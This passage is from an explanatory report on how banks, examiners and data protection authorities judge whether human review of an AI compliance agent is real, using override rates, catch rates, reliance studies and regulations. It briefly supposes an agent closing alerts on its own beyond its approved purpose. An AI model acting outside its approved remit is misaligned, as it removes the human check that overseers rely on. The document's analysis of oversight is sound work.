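Suppose the agent recommended closing 9,500 of the 10,000 alerts and escalating 500, and the investigators overrode 100 of these recommendations, a rate of 1%. If they disagreed with both kinds of recommendation at the same rate, 95 of those overrides would be upward and 5 downward. But all 100 could be downward, which would mean the investigators rejected 20% of the recommended escalations and accepted every recommended closure.

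The investigators might even have been right every time they overrode the agent. Suppose 100 of the 500 recommended escalations were wrong, and the investigators closed exactly those. Suppose also that 95 of the 9,500 recommended closures were wrong, and the investigators approved every closure. Every override then corrected an error, and the review caught 100 of the 195 errors, or 51%. Those figures are respectable, but the review caught none of the wrong closures, so the bank failed to look into 95 customers it should have.

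This pattern is plausible because a downward override saves work and an upward one creates it. A bank can detect it by calculating separate override rates for recommended closures and recommended escalations. The equation and the limit on the catch rate then apply to each group separately. For the closures in this example, r is 0 and e is 1%, so the catch rate is also 0. The overall figures hid this because they combined the 500 alerts that investigators reviewed well with the 9,500 that they didn't review.

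### When nobody overrides anything

How strongly an override rate of zero suggests rubber-stamping depends on how many decisions it covers. If each sign-off has a probability p of being an override, the chance of seeing none in n sign-offs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, a shortcut called the rule of three. After 300 sign-offs without an override, the bank can be 95% confident that the underlying override rate is below about 1%.

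Drug researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and also works for subgroups. A bank could therefore apply it to closures and escalations separately. If reviewers overrode none of 9,500 closures, the upper limit on the underlying rate would be about 0.03%. For escalations, with no overrides among only 500, the limit would be higher, at about 0.6%.

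The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners exact figures for checking a random sample of a bank's work. Under the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), an examiner who finds no faults in 299 items can conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%. With 59 faultless items, the examiner can conclude that it's below 5%. The booklet adds that no sample can prove a rate of exactly zero, which would require checking every item.

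The rule and the limit on the catch rate together show that one person's clean record may mean little. An investigator who signs 300 recommendations from the agent that is wrong on 2% of alerts will see about 6 errors. If she overrides nothing, her underlying override rate is probably below 1%, so her catch rate is probably below 1% ÷ 2%, or 50%. She may be reading nothing, or she may usually catch two errors in five and have had an unlucky month. After 3,000 sign-offs without an override, the limit on her catch rate falls to 5%, and bad luck is no longer a believable explanation.

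The rule depends on several assumptions:

- Each decision is a separate chance to override. Forty alerts about the same restaurant's deposits may amount to one decision that the investigator recorded 40 times.
- The underlying rate stays the same throughout. If the vendor updates the agent halfway through, the bank should start a new count.
- Nobody picked the period or the person because there were no overrides. In a large department, some investigators will have long runs without one by chance.
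- There are more than about 30 decisions. Below that, the shortcut becomes inaccurate and the bank should use the exact formula.

The result is also an upper limit, not an estimate. A team with 60 sign-offs and no overrides gets a limit of 5%, but its actual rate could be much lower.

A lack of overrides does not show a lack of errors. Ten thousand sign-offs without an override put the underlying override rate below 0.03%. That limit applies to the agent's error rate only if the investigators would have caught every error. If they catch 5% of errors, the limit is 20 times higher, at 0.6%, and if they catch none, there is no limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about claims that a drug caused no harm, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. The same question applies to Sardine's claim that its agent "onboarded no bad actors".

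### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

A bank should want its reviewers to follow an AI when it's right and override it when it's wrong, which psychologists and computer scientists call "appropriate reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer to match it. The review concludes that neither rate shows whether reliance was appropriate. An override rate doesn't either, because it also leaves out whether the AI was right.

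The older way to measure it is to count over-reliance, where people accept wrong advice, and under-reliance, where they reject correct advice. In a bank's terms, the over-reliance rate is 1 − d and the under-reliance rate is f. A newer approach, which 10 of the 22 studies used, also considers what people thought before they saw the advice. It measures how often people who were initially wrong switched when the AI was right (relative AI reliance), and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance).

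A bank could calculate both if its investigators recorded a provisional outcome before seeing the agent's recommendation, and if it later established the right answers. Suppose they do this for a random 1,000 alerts from the invented queue, and their first view differs from the recommendation on 60 of them:

| Who was right | Alerts | Investigator switched to the agent's view | Investigator kept her own view |
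|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Investigator | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The log would show 10 overrides, a rate of 1%. Relative AI reliance is 41 out of 45, or 91%, so the investigators were good at accepting correct advice. Relative self-reliance is only 6 out of 15, or 40%. In the other nine cases, the investigator had the right answer but gave it up because the agent disagreed.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The investigators followed the agent in 50 of the 60 disagreements and ended up with 13 wrong outcomes. If the evidence was good enough to settle every disagreement, a perfect judge who also had to follow the agent 50 times would still have made 5 mistakes, because the agent was right only 45 times. So 5 of the 13 mistakes come from following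 the agent too often, and the other 8 from following it on the wrong alerts. Telling the investigators to override more could fix the 5, but fixing the 8 would take better evidence or better judgement. Following the agent every time would have produced 15 mistakes, so the investigators' review reduced the total by two.

That comparison counts all mistakes equally. Guo and colleagues let the researcher give different outcomes different scores, so a bank could count a missed launderer as worse than an unnecessary escalation.

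Measures based on an investigator's first view don't cover alerts where the investigator and the agent agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred in those cases, because the person might have reached the same answer without the AI. Suppose both were wrong on 5 of the other 940 alerts. The agent then made 20 errors in all and the investigators caught 6, a catch rate of 30%, compared with their relative self-reliance of 40%. A bank can use the 40% to judge whether its investigators resist bad advice, but it needs the 30% to work out how many errors get through its review.

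Some experiments didn't record people's judgments before they saw the AI's advice. For these, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't, and used the difference to work out how often the first group had accepted correct and incorrect advice. A bank could do the same by giving some investigators the same alerts without the agent's recommendation, though it would still need to know the correct decision for each alert.

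The car-price experiment illustrates why the catch rate needs reporting separately from overall accuracy. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications, with explanations. The second group had a lower override rate than the first (25.9% against 35.1%) and made more accurate final decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), but its catch rate was lower (35.4% against 43.8%). Its members agreed with the AI more often, which improved their results because the AI was usually right, and agreeing every time would have given them 75% accuracy.

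Mishra and colleagues traced much of the effect to cases where the two assessments matched. Seeing the match lowered participants' catch rate on those cases from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the AI was no more likely to be right when its assessments matched than when they conflicted. Both assessments came from the same model, so they were not independent. A compliance agent that presents several of its own findings as supporting the same conclusion could affect investigators similarly, and the bank would see only a lower override rate and, quite possibly, better overall accuracy.

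The size of the effect in a bank would be hard to predict from this research. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise and 7 used a simulated AI. The researchers also knew the right answers, which they needed to calculate these measures.

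## How bank examiners read overrides, from credit scores to compliance agents

US bank examiners have asked about overrides since at least 1997, when the question concerned credit scores. A low override rate was reassuring in lending because it meant that loan officers were following a model the bank had tested. A bank may hope that examiners will read a low rate for its compliance agent the same way, but the agencies wrote their guidance on overrides for other kinds of model and withdrew its main texts in April 2026.

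### Overrides of a credit score

A credit score ranks loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. The bank approves most applicants above a cut-off score and declines most below it, but a loan officer may override that result. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the regulator OCC to all national banks, sorts these overrides by cause. Policy overrides follow special rules management has set for certain applications. Informational overrides rest on something the model doesn't take into account, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to count each kind and measure how well those decisions turned out.

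The bulletin also defined two override rates. The low-side rate is the share of applicants scoring below the cut-off whom the bank approves, and the high-side rate is the share scoring above it whom the bank declines. If a higher score means a safer borrower, a low-side override treats the applicant as less risky than the model did. It therefore corresponds to a downward override of a compliance agent, such as closing an alert that the agent would escalate. A high-side override corresponds to an upward override.

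Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, with 600 above the cut-off and 400 below. The bank declines 18 of the 600, a high-side rate of 3%, and approves 48 of the 400, a low-side rate of 12%. Those 48 approvals are also 7.6% of all the bank's approvals and 4.8% of all applicants. The OCC noted that the industry calculated these rates in different ways and recommended dividing by the number of applicants on the same side of the cut-off. Calculating separate override rates for an agent's recommended closures and escalations is the same precaution.

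Some banks used a cut-off band instead of a single score. For example, a bank might send everyone who scored between 190 and 210 to an analyst and leave those applicants out of its override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to use the upper score as the cut-off. If a bank approves 15 of the 300 applicants below 190 and 110 of the 200 in the band, its low-side override rate is 5% when it leaves out the band and 25% under the OCC's method.

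A compliance agent that makes no recommendation on its hardest alerts leaves a similar gap in the figures. The OCC's solution doesn't fit, because these alerts have no score to place on one side of a cut-off, but its reason for examining the band still applies. Decisions on marginal applicants help show how good the model is, and a bank that leaves them out of its analysis loses that information.

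### What examiners disliked about a high rate

The OCC's main concern was that "an excessive level of overrides negates the use of scoring models". A bank that has tested a scoring model knows roughly what share of its approved borrowers will default. If loan officers keep approving people below the cut-off, that estimate no longer describes the loans the bank is making. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, took the same view in 2007. *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its examination manual for credit card lending, equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score. Overrides could also compromise later tests of the model, because the results would reflect staff decisions as well as the model's scores.

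The FDIC asked its examiners to review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the reports and tracked performance, and determine whether overrides had affected the quality of the bank's loans. A high count was therefore a reason to look further, and examiners could tell from the loans whether it mattered.

Both agencies accepted that a bank might have good reasons for a temporary rise in overrides. When an automated system replaces human judgement, staff may override it often until they have some confidence in it. The OCC wanted banks to phase out overrides that hadn't proved effective. Reviewers might well follow the same pattern with a new compliance agent, overriding it often at first and less later. In lending, the bank can check whether the fall in overrides was justified by comparing how the loans performed, but it has no comparable results for alerts.

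A second concern was discrimination. Wayne Rushton, a senior OCC official, said in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* that frequent overrides create a risk that a bank won't apply its lending criteria uniformly. US law prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. If two applicants score 195 against a cut-off of 200, and the loan officer approves one and declines the other, the difference can't be due to their scores. The OCC told its examiners to focus particularly on overrides and to compare applicants like these.

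A bank with a very low override rate can still fail that comparison, which measures who benefited from overrides rather than how many there were. So even in lending, a low rate didn't show that staff made sound decisions.

### The unwritten 10% rule

Lenders came to believe that examiners used a numerical threshold for overrides. A reader asked Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999), a column for bank compliance staff, whether examiners looked for discrimination once a lender overrode more than 10% of credit scores. The column answered "more or less" yes, at least at the OCC, citing "the word on the street". But it warned that the guideline did not appear in the examination procedures and could change at any time, and it advised lenders to start an audit at 5% or even less.

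This is hearsay about what examiners did, and it differs from the OCC's published position. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC told each bank to set its own maximum override rates and monitor them to see whether the model was missing something important. What counted as excessive depended on the product, the purpose of the model and how far the bank had moved from human to automated decisions. A universal limit would also have needed a standard denominator. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the low-side rate of 12% exceeds the 10% limit, but dividing the same 48 approvals by all applicants gives 4.8%, which is below even the stricter 5% limit.

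Compliance Action also gave the sound advice to check the results of overrides, but its test was unfair to loan officers. It claimed that if a disproportionate number of loans in collection were ones the score would have declined, this was "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". Suppose the model predicts that 9% of applicants just below the cut-off will default, and 2% of those above it. If loans approved by override default at 5%, they will be overrepresented among loans in collection, even though the loan officer picked applicants who did much better than the model predicted for people with their scores. The bank may still find a 5% default rate too risky, but it should judge the officer's skill by comparing the 5% with the 9%.

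### Overrides as a sign of a faulty model

In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models of every kind, not just credit scores. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to the text published by the FDIC (2024), which adopted the guidance in 2017, overrides indicate that a model "is not performing as intended or has limitations" in some respect. Under the guidance, banks should find out why staff override a model and track how well the overrides perform. A high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revision, as are overrides that consistently improve on its results. The passage gives no threshold for a high rate and doesn't discuss low rates.

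In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts, the careful investigators' overrides reduced the number of wrong outcomes from 200 to 89. Under the 2011 guidance, that improvement would count against the agent, because its reviewers evidently know or notice something the agent misses, but it is also very good evidence that the human review is real. Both conclusions depend on knowing which overrides were right.

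In the FDIC's text, the agencies also warned that people who use a model tend to challenge it selectively. Users are less likely to object to a result that benefits them, and they concentrate on whatever affects their measured performance or pay. An investigator with a daily target benefits from a recommendation to close an alert, so if she rarely overrides such recommendations, that is weak evidence that they are right. The agencies advised banks to also seek criticism from people outside the business line that uses the model. For alerts, that might mean having staff who don't share the investigators' targets check some of the closures.

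The guidance also covers benchmarking, which means comparing a model's output with an alternative estimate. A close match is evidence for the model, but banks should interpret it with caution to avoid "a false degree of comfort". For an agent, the decision of a second investigator who hasn't seen the agent's answer is a better benchmark than a reviewer's sign-off.

One passage comes close to treating a record of changes as proof of real human influence. Under it, validators, the staff who test a model independently of the people who built it, need enough standing in the bank to get problems fixed. The bank may demonstrate this with a pattern of actual cases in which it "appropriately changed" a model because of their work. Similarly, an override log with upward overrides that led to full case investigations shows that investigators have some authority to disagree with the agent and have used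 it. The log can't show how many other times they should have disagreed, and somebody still has to judge whether the changes were appropriate.

The United Arab Emirates has a stricter rule. *Input and Output Overrides*, a section of the model standards issued by the country's central bank (CBUAE), requires banks to limit how often and how far staff override models. If staff override a model "frequently and materially", the bank must not consider it fit for purpose and must recalibrate or replace it. Staff must document and justify each override and get it approved. The risk management function must review overrides by business lines before they take effect, and the board receives reports on them.

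These rules suit a bank whose sales staff want to change inconvenient results. CBUAE makes this purpose fairly clear by prohibiting banks from ignoring an approved model's output on the grounds that it doesn't meet commercial expectations. If a bank applied the same rules to a compliance agent, an investigator would need permission to escalate an alert against the agent's advice, but not to agree with it. The override rate would probably fall, partly because of the paperwork. The requirement that overrides be material as well as frequent is more useful. In the example of one month's log, it would distinguish the 18 bigger changes from the 12 changes from "dismiss" to "monitor".

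### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement about models that support anti-money-laundering compliance. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the model risk booklet in the agency's examiner handbook and its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including the appendix with the override definitions.

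SR 26-2 does not use the word "override", and it no longer has a passage telling banks to analyse overrides. The nearest term is "overlay", an adjustment that a bank makes to a model's output, which the agencies mention as one possible response when a model stops performing as expected. The agencies kept the broader principles that banks should compare a model's output with real outcomes and that objective experts with enough standing to bring about changes should challenge the model. An examiner can still ask about overrides under those principles.

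The new guidance also has less force. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies promised not to criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

For many alerts, the guidance now covers neither the rule that raises the alert nor the agent that investigates it. The agencies excluded deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which probably include the fixed rule on cash amounts that flagged the hypothetical restaurant. They also excluded generative and agentic AI, such as the agent that investigated the alert, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving". A conventional statistical model that ranked alerts by risk between those two steps would still be in scope.

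The agencies expect banks to use their existing risk management to guide how they choose controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. A commentator in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that this left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents themselves.

The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to request public comment "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including AI agents. They do not appear to have done so by the end of November 2026. A separate FDIC request mentions agentic AI, but it concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

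### What examiners can ask about an agent now

The OCC has since filled part of the gap for the banks it supervises. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), named after the federal government's new term for AI. The framework has 16 components, including performance monitoring, documentation and "human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls". A person in the loop typically approves an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system and can step in.

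The framework doesn't set a required override rate because it sets no requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no supervisory expectations. Another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), notes that the OCC wrote mostly about what banks "may" or "could" do and expects to keep updating the text. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, but a bank can reasonably prepare for questions that the OCC has suggested to its examiners.

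One of those questions is whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene in higher-consequence uses, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). These closely match the conditions for a substantive review. A record of overrides is relevant to authority, because it shows that some investigators have disagreed with the agent. It shows less about information, so an examiner would want to see what was on the investigator's screen. An examiner can also question whether an investigator with 90 seconds per alert has the practical ability to intervene, whatever her override rate.

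Examiners may also ask whether the agent is doing the job the bank approved it for. Mayer Brown explains that, under the framework, examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank has approved its agent only to recommend outcomes, but a software setting lets it close some alerts by itself. An examiner could object even if every closure was right. The override rate wouldn't show the problem, because those alerts never reached an investigator.

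The OCC's framework has no general ban on automatic decisions. The highest of its four illustrative risk tiers includes partly or fully autonomous uses with a high financial or consumer impact, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Higher-risk uses may call for more substantive human oversight, but the OCC didn't assign fixed controls to each tier. So KPMG's statement that regulators will not accept an AI's final decision on an alert is better understood as a prediction than as a published OCC rule.

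Examiners may also consider whether a decision is reversible. A bank can reopen an alert that an agent wrongly closed, but only after someone discovers the mistake. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework also draws attention to records that let a bank reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. With a good reconstruction of the restaurant alert, an examiner could see which deposits the agent considered and which of them the investigator opened.

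News reports suggest that examiners were asking about AI before the framework came out. In June 2026 three unnamed sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about human oversight and asking them to map their use of AI in areas that included customer identity checks and sanctions screening (CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). In October, sources described to Reuters questions about whether humans remain involved in key decisions and whether banks can audit what their agents decide (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). Those questions centred on agents in areas such as cybersecurity, so they are weaker evidence about alert reviews.

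In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC also supported a "measured approach" to AI agents that keeps human oversight embedded in workflows, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). That wording is compatible with an override rate of either zero or 20%.

Examiners who specialise in money laundering can also use the FFIEC manual, which predates these agents. It has them focus mainly on how the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. If an agent is involved, they can ask who may close an alert, how the bank checks closures and whether staffing determines how closely people review alerts. But under FinCEN's 2025 answers, banks don't have to document a decision not to file, so examiners may have no grounds to demand more for a closed alert than the agent's short statement and a sign-off.

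An examiner would learn more from a sample of closed alerts than from the bank's override rate, because she would be testing the decisions themselves, including those where the agent and investigator agreed. Suppose she draws 59 alerts at random from 9,500 that the agent recommended closing and investigators then closed. She reads the underlying evidence before the agent's rationale, looking for closures that no reasonable investigator would have made. If she finds none, she can use the OCC's sampling tables to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are faulty. Up to about 475 closures could still be faulty, so she might want a larger sample.

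Vendors offer more precise numbers than regulators do. Anaptyss' *SR 11-7 Compliance*, a company blog post, gives the example of an alert for when staff override more than 5% of a model's decisions in a quarter. SR 11-7 never contained that figure and is no longer in force. A bank might still find the alert useful for spotting changes. But in the example of one month's log, measures of the override rate ranged from 3% to 25%, so the bank would have to define an override before it could tell whether it had exceeded the limit.

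### Why the lending interpretation doesn't transfer

In lending, a low override rate was a good sign because the model was the control and loan officers' discretion could weaken it. The bank had tested the model on past borrowers and set the cut-off according to the losses it would accept, so staff who rarely departed from the cut-off were following bank policy. In alert review, the investigator is supposed to be the control on the agent, so a low override rate is not reassuring by itself.

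Under the OCC's 1997 credit scoring bulletin, the acceptable override rate depended partly on whether the model was a tool for human decision-makers or made decisions itself. If a bank based its decisions on both a model and human judgement, management was supposed to regularly confirm that both were valid. Vendors and banks that describe an agent's output as only a recommendation are treating the agent as a tool. By the 1997 standard, they would have to test the investigators' judgement as well as the agent's, and a low override rate doesn't test either.

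Lenders could also check their overrides against what borrowers did. The OCC noted that a borrower's creditworthiness might not become apparent for 18 to 24 months after the loan, but the bank did eventually find out. The feedback was incomplete, because it never saw whether the people it declined would have repaid. According to the FDIC, model developers had to make assumptions about how those people would have behaved. Alert review has its own blind spot, on the opposite side:

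| Human decision | In lending | In alert review |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the case as less serious than the system did | Approves an applicant below the cut-off, who then repays or defaults | Closes an alert the agent would escalate, and seldom learns more |
| Treats the case as more serious than the system did | Declines an applicant above the cut-off, and never sees whether they would have repaid | Escalates an alert the agent would close, and further research produces more evidence |

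The blind spot in alert review is also much larger, because most alerts are closed. If a lender's staff wrongly followed a bad scoring model, defaults would rise among approved borrowers. But a bank whose investigators wrongly followed a bad agent might see no comparable signal, and its override rate would stay low.

Incentives also differ between lending and compliance. A loan officer who approves someone below the cut-off may gain a customer, so a maximum override rate limits a decision she has reason to make too often. An investigator already has reason to avoid upward overrides, because they create work, and a maximum would give her another. Suppose a bank sets the limit at 5% and its agent is wrong on 8% of alerts. Investigators who corrected every error and changed nothing else would exceed the limit. To meet it, they would have to let at least three-eighths of the errors through.

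Comparing similar cases is the method that transfers best from lending. Suppose two restaurants make nearly identical deposits, the agent recommends closing both alerts, and the investigator escalates only one. An examiner can ask her what she saw in that file that she didn't see in the other. She might have had a good reason, such as a recent change in deposit habits, or she might have reacted to the owner's foreign name. One such pair can reveal more about her judgement than a year of override rates, and the examiner can also look for pairs among the cases where she agreed with the agent.

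## How UK and EU data protection law treats routine agreement

US bank examiners treated frequent overrides in lending as a warning sign. Data protection authorities in the UK and the EU worry instead that people agree with a system so routinely that the system is really making the decisions. Their rules protect the customer and cover only some of what a bank does with an alert.

### When a signed decision still counts as automated

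The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use personal data, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Article 22 of the EU version restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The restriction doesn't apply when a human makes the decision with help from software, so organisations have a reason to have a person sign off on what their systems recommend.

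In 2019 Binns and Gallo, two staff members of the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote in *Automated Decision Making* that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Reviewers have to weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available input data along with other factors, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

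### The ICO's test for routine agreement

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted regular risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

The ICO later made both points in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, part of its guidance on AI. It describes analysing why and how many times reviewers accepted or rejected the AI's output as "a key part" of monitoring risk. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show they genuinely assessed it, the ICO says their decisions "may effectively be classed as solely automated".

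That test has two conditions, and an override rate is relevant only to the first, whether reviewers routinely agree. A bank whose investigators accept 99.9% of recommendations can still pass if it can show that they assessed each one. Even if they routinely agree and the bank cannot show that they assessed the recommendations, it only "may" have been making automated decisions.

The ICO tells organisations to keep risk within "target levels" but gives no figure for agreement or overrides. When outcomes go beyond the target, it suggests organisations might temporarily increase human scrutiny, or make sure they have a lawful basis and safeguards in case the process has become fully automated. The ICO doesn't suggest asking reviewers to disagree more.

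In the same guidance, the ICO considers it arguable that review is not meaningful enough if reviewers can use only the data that the system used. This is a problem for an investigator who reads only the compliance agent's file on the restaurant, because she has no additional information to bring to the decision. She would have some if she phoned the branch or asked the owner why his deposits had changed.

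### What the 2025 Act changed

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. She calls the change a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the ICO's long-standing view into the statute.

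A British bank can now let software make many significant decisions, as long as it gives the customer information about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Relabelling a rubber-stamped process as automated is therefore easier in the UK than in the EU. But LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report on human review, warns that the duty to explain decisions clearly may keep organisations from using this freedom widely. Banks have a particular difficulty, because an explanation might reveal the bank's suspicions to a suspect.

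Under the Act, the bank still needs explicit consent, or must meet one of two other narrow conditions, if the agent relies on sensitive data, such as payments that reveal a customer's religion. The Act also bars the bank from basing an automated decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of pre-approved purposes that includes preventing crime. A bank relying on crime prevention would lose its legal basis if its human review turned out to be a formality.

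The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, human involvement is meaningful if the person:

- reviews the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- is able to influence that outcome
- has the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
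- takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. The ICO considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It also tells organisations to record how the human was involved. This chapter sets no agreement or override rate.

The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that if people challenge automated decisions and reviewers regularly change them, the system may have a fault. Reviewers make these changes after the decision has taken effect, and only when someone has complained. Suppose a bank's software freezes 1,000 accounts, 50 customers object and staff unfreeze 20. The reversal rate is 40% of challenged freezes and 2% of all freezes. Neither figure is an override rate, because nobody reviewed the freezes before they took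 effect.

This guidance is not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation text, and the ICO says it will withdraw the previous version only once the new one is finished. By July the consultation had closed, and the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gave winter 2026 as the publication date. On 13 November the contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is also due, and the ICO will draw on a call for evidence about AI agents that closed on 20 November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

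### Recruiters who only glanced at the low scores

The ICO has already applied the idea to real employers. It spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes evidence suggesting that it did more than that. Hiring managers could see every candidate's score and answers and chose whom to take forward, but they were often unlikely to review the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

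In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped those rejections and that they are solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject each candidate.

The ICO based that conclusion on how the manager worked, which an override rate could easily have hidden. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 candidates and advises rejecting the other 70. The manager reads the 30 closely and turns down 9, then rejects all 70 after a glance. Her override rate of 9% looks like independent judgement, even though the software in effect decided the 70 rejections.

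The same split could occur in an alert queue, but with a different legal result. In the earlier example, investigators overrode 20% of the recommended escalations and none of the recommended closures. A data protection authority would look mainly at the escalations, because they could hurt the customer. The same log could satisfy that authority and still alarm someone checking for missed laundering, who would look at the closures.

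### SCHUFA and the score that settles the matter

In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered when a system has enough influence over a decision to count as making it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan, and that person wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

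The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, claimed it had made no decision.

The German court that referred SCHUFA had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This is in effect an agreement rate for unfavourable scores, and the Court of Justice gave it legal weight without saying how high it had to be. SCHUFA is therefore the best legal support for treating routine agreement as evidence.

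But the judgment leaves open what happens if a lender's staff examine every file and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Under the ICO's test, evidence that staff assessed each file would help the lender. Under SCHUFA, their care might not matter much if the score nearly always determines the result. UK courts can take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

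A compliance agent differs from a credit bureau because the bank usually runs the agent and can explain its own decision. The reasoning about credit bureaus is easiest to extend to an outside company whose risk ratings many banks rely on when refusing customers. Extending it to a recommendation passed between two teams in the same bank is more speculative.

### Uber's human reviewers

In one of several rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human intervention in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for alleged fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were human because staff on its risk team investigated and two of them had to agree. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

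This matters to banks that answer doubts about their reviews by adding a second signature. Two people who follow the software provide no more independent judgement than one. The ruling also didn't depend on how often Uber's staff agreed with the software.

In a later and larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for not telling drivers enough about it. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and the case is still undecided. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating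 driver suspensions*. That would be a weak defence if the reviews happened only after drivers had lost access. In the UK, the ICO counts a person's involvement only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision.

### Article 14 and financial crime tools

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles concern the ability to override, and neither specifies how often overseers should do so.

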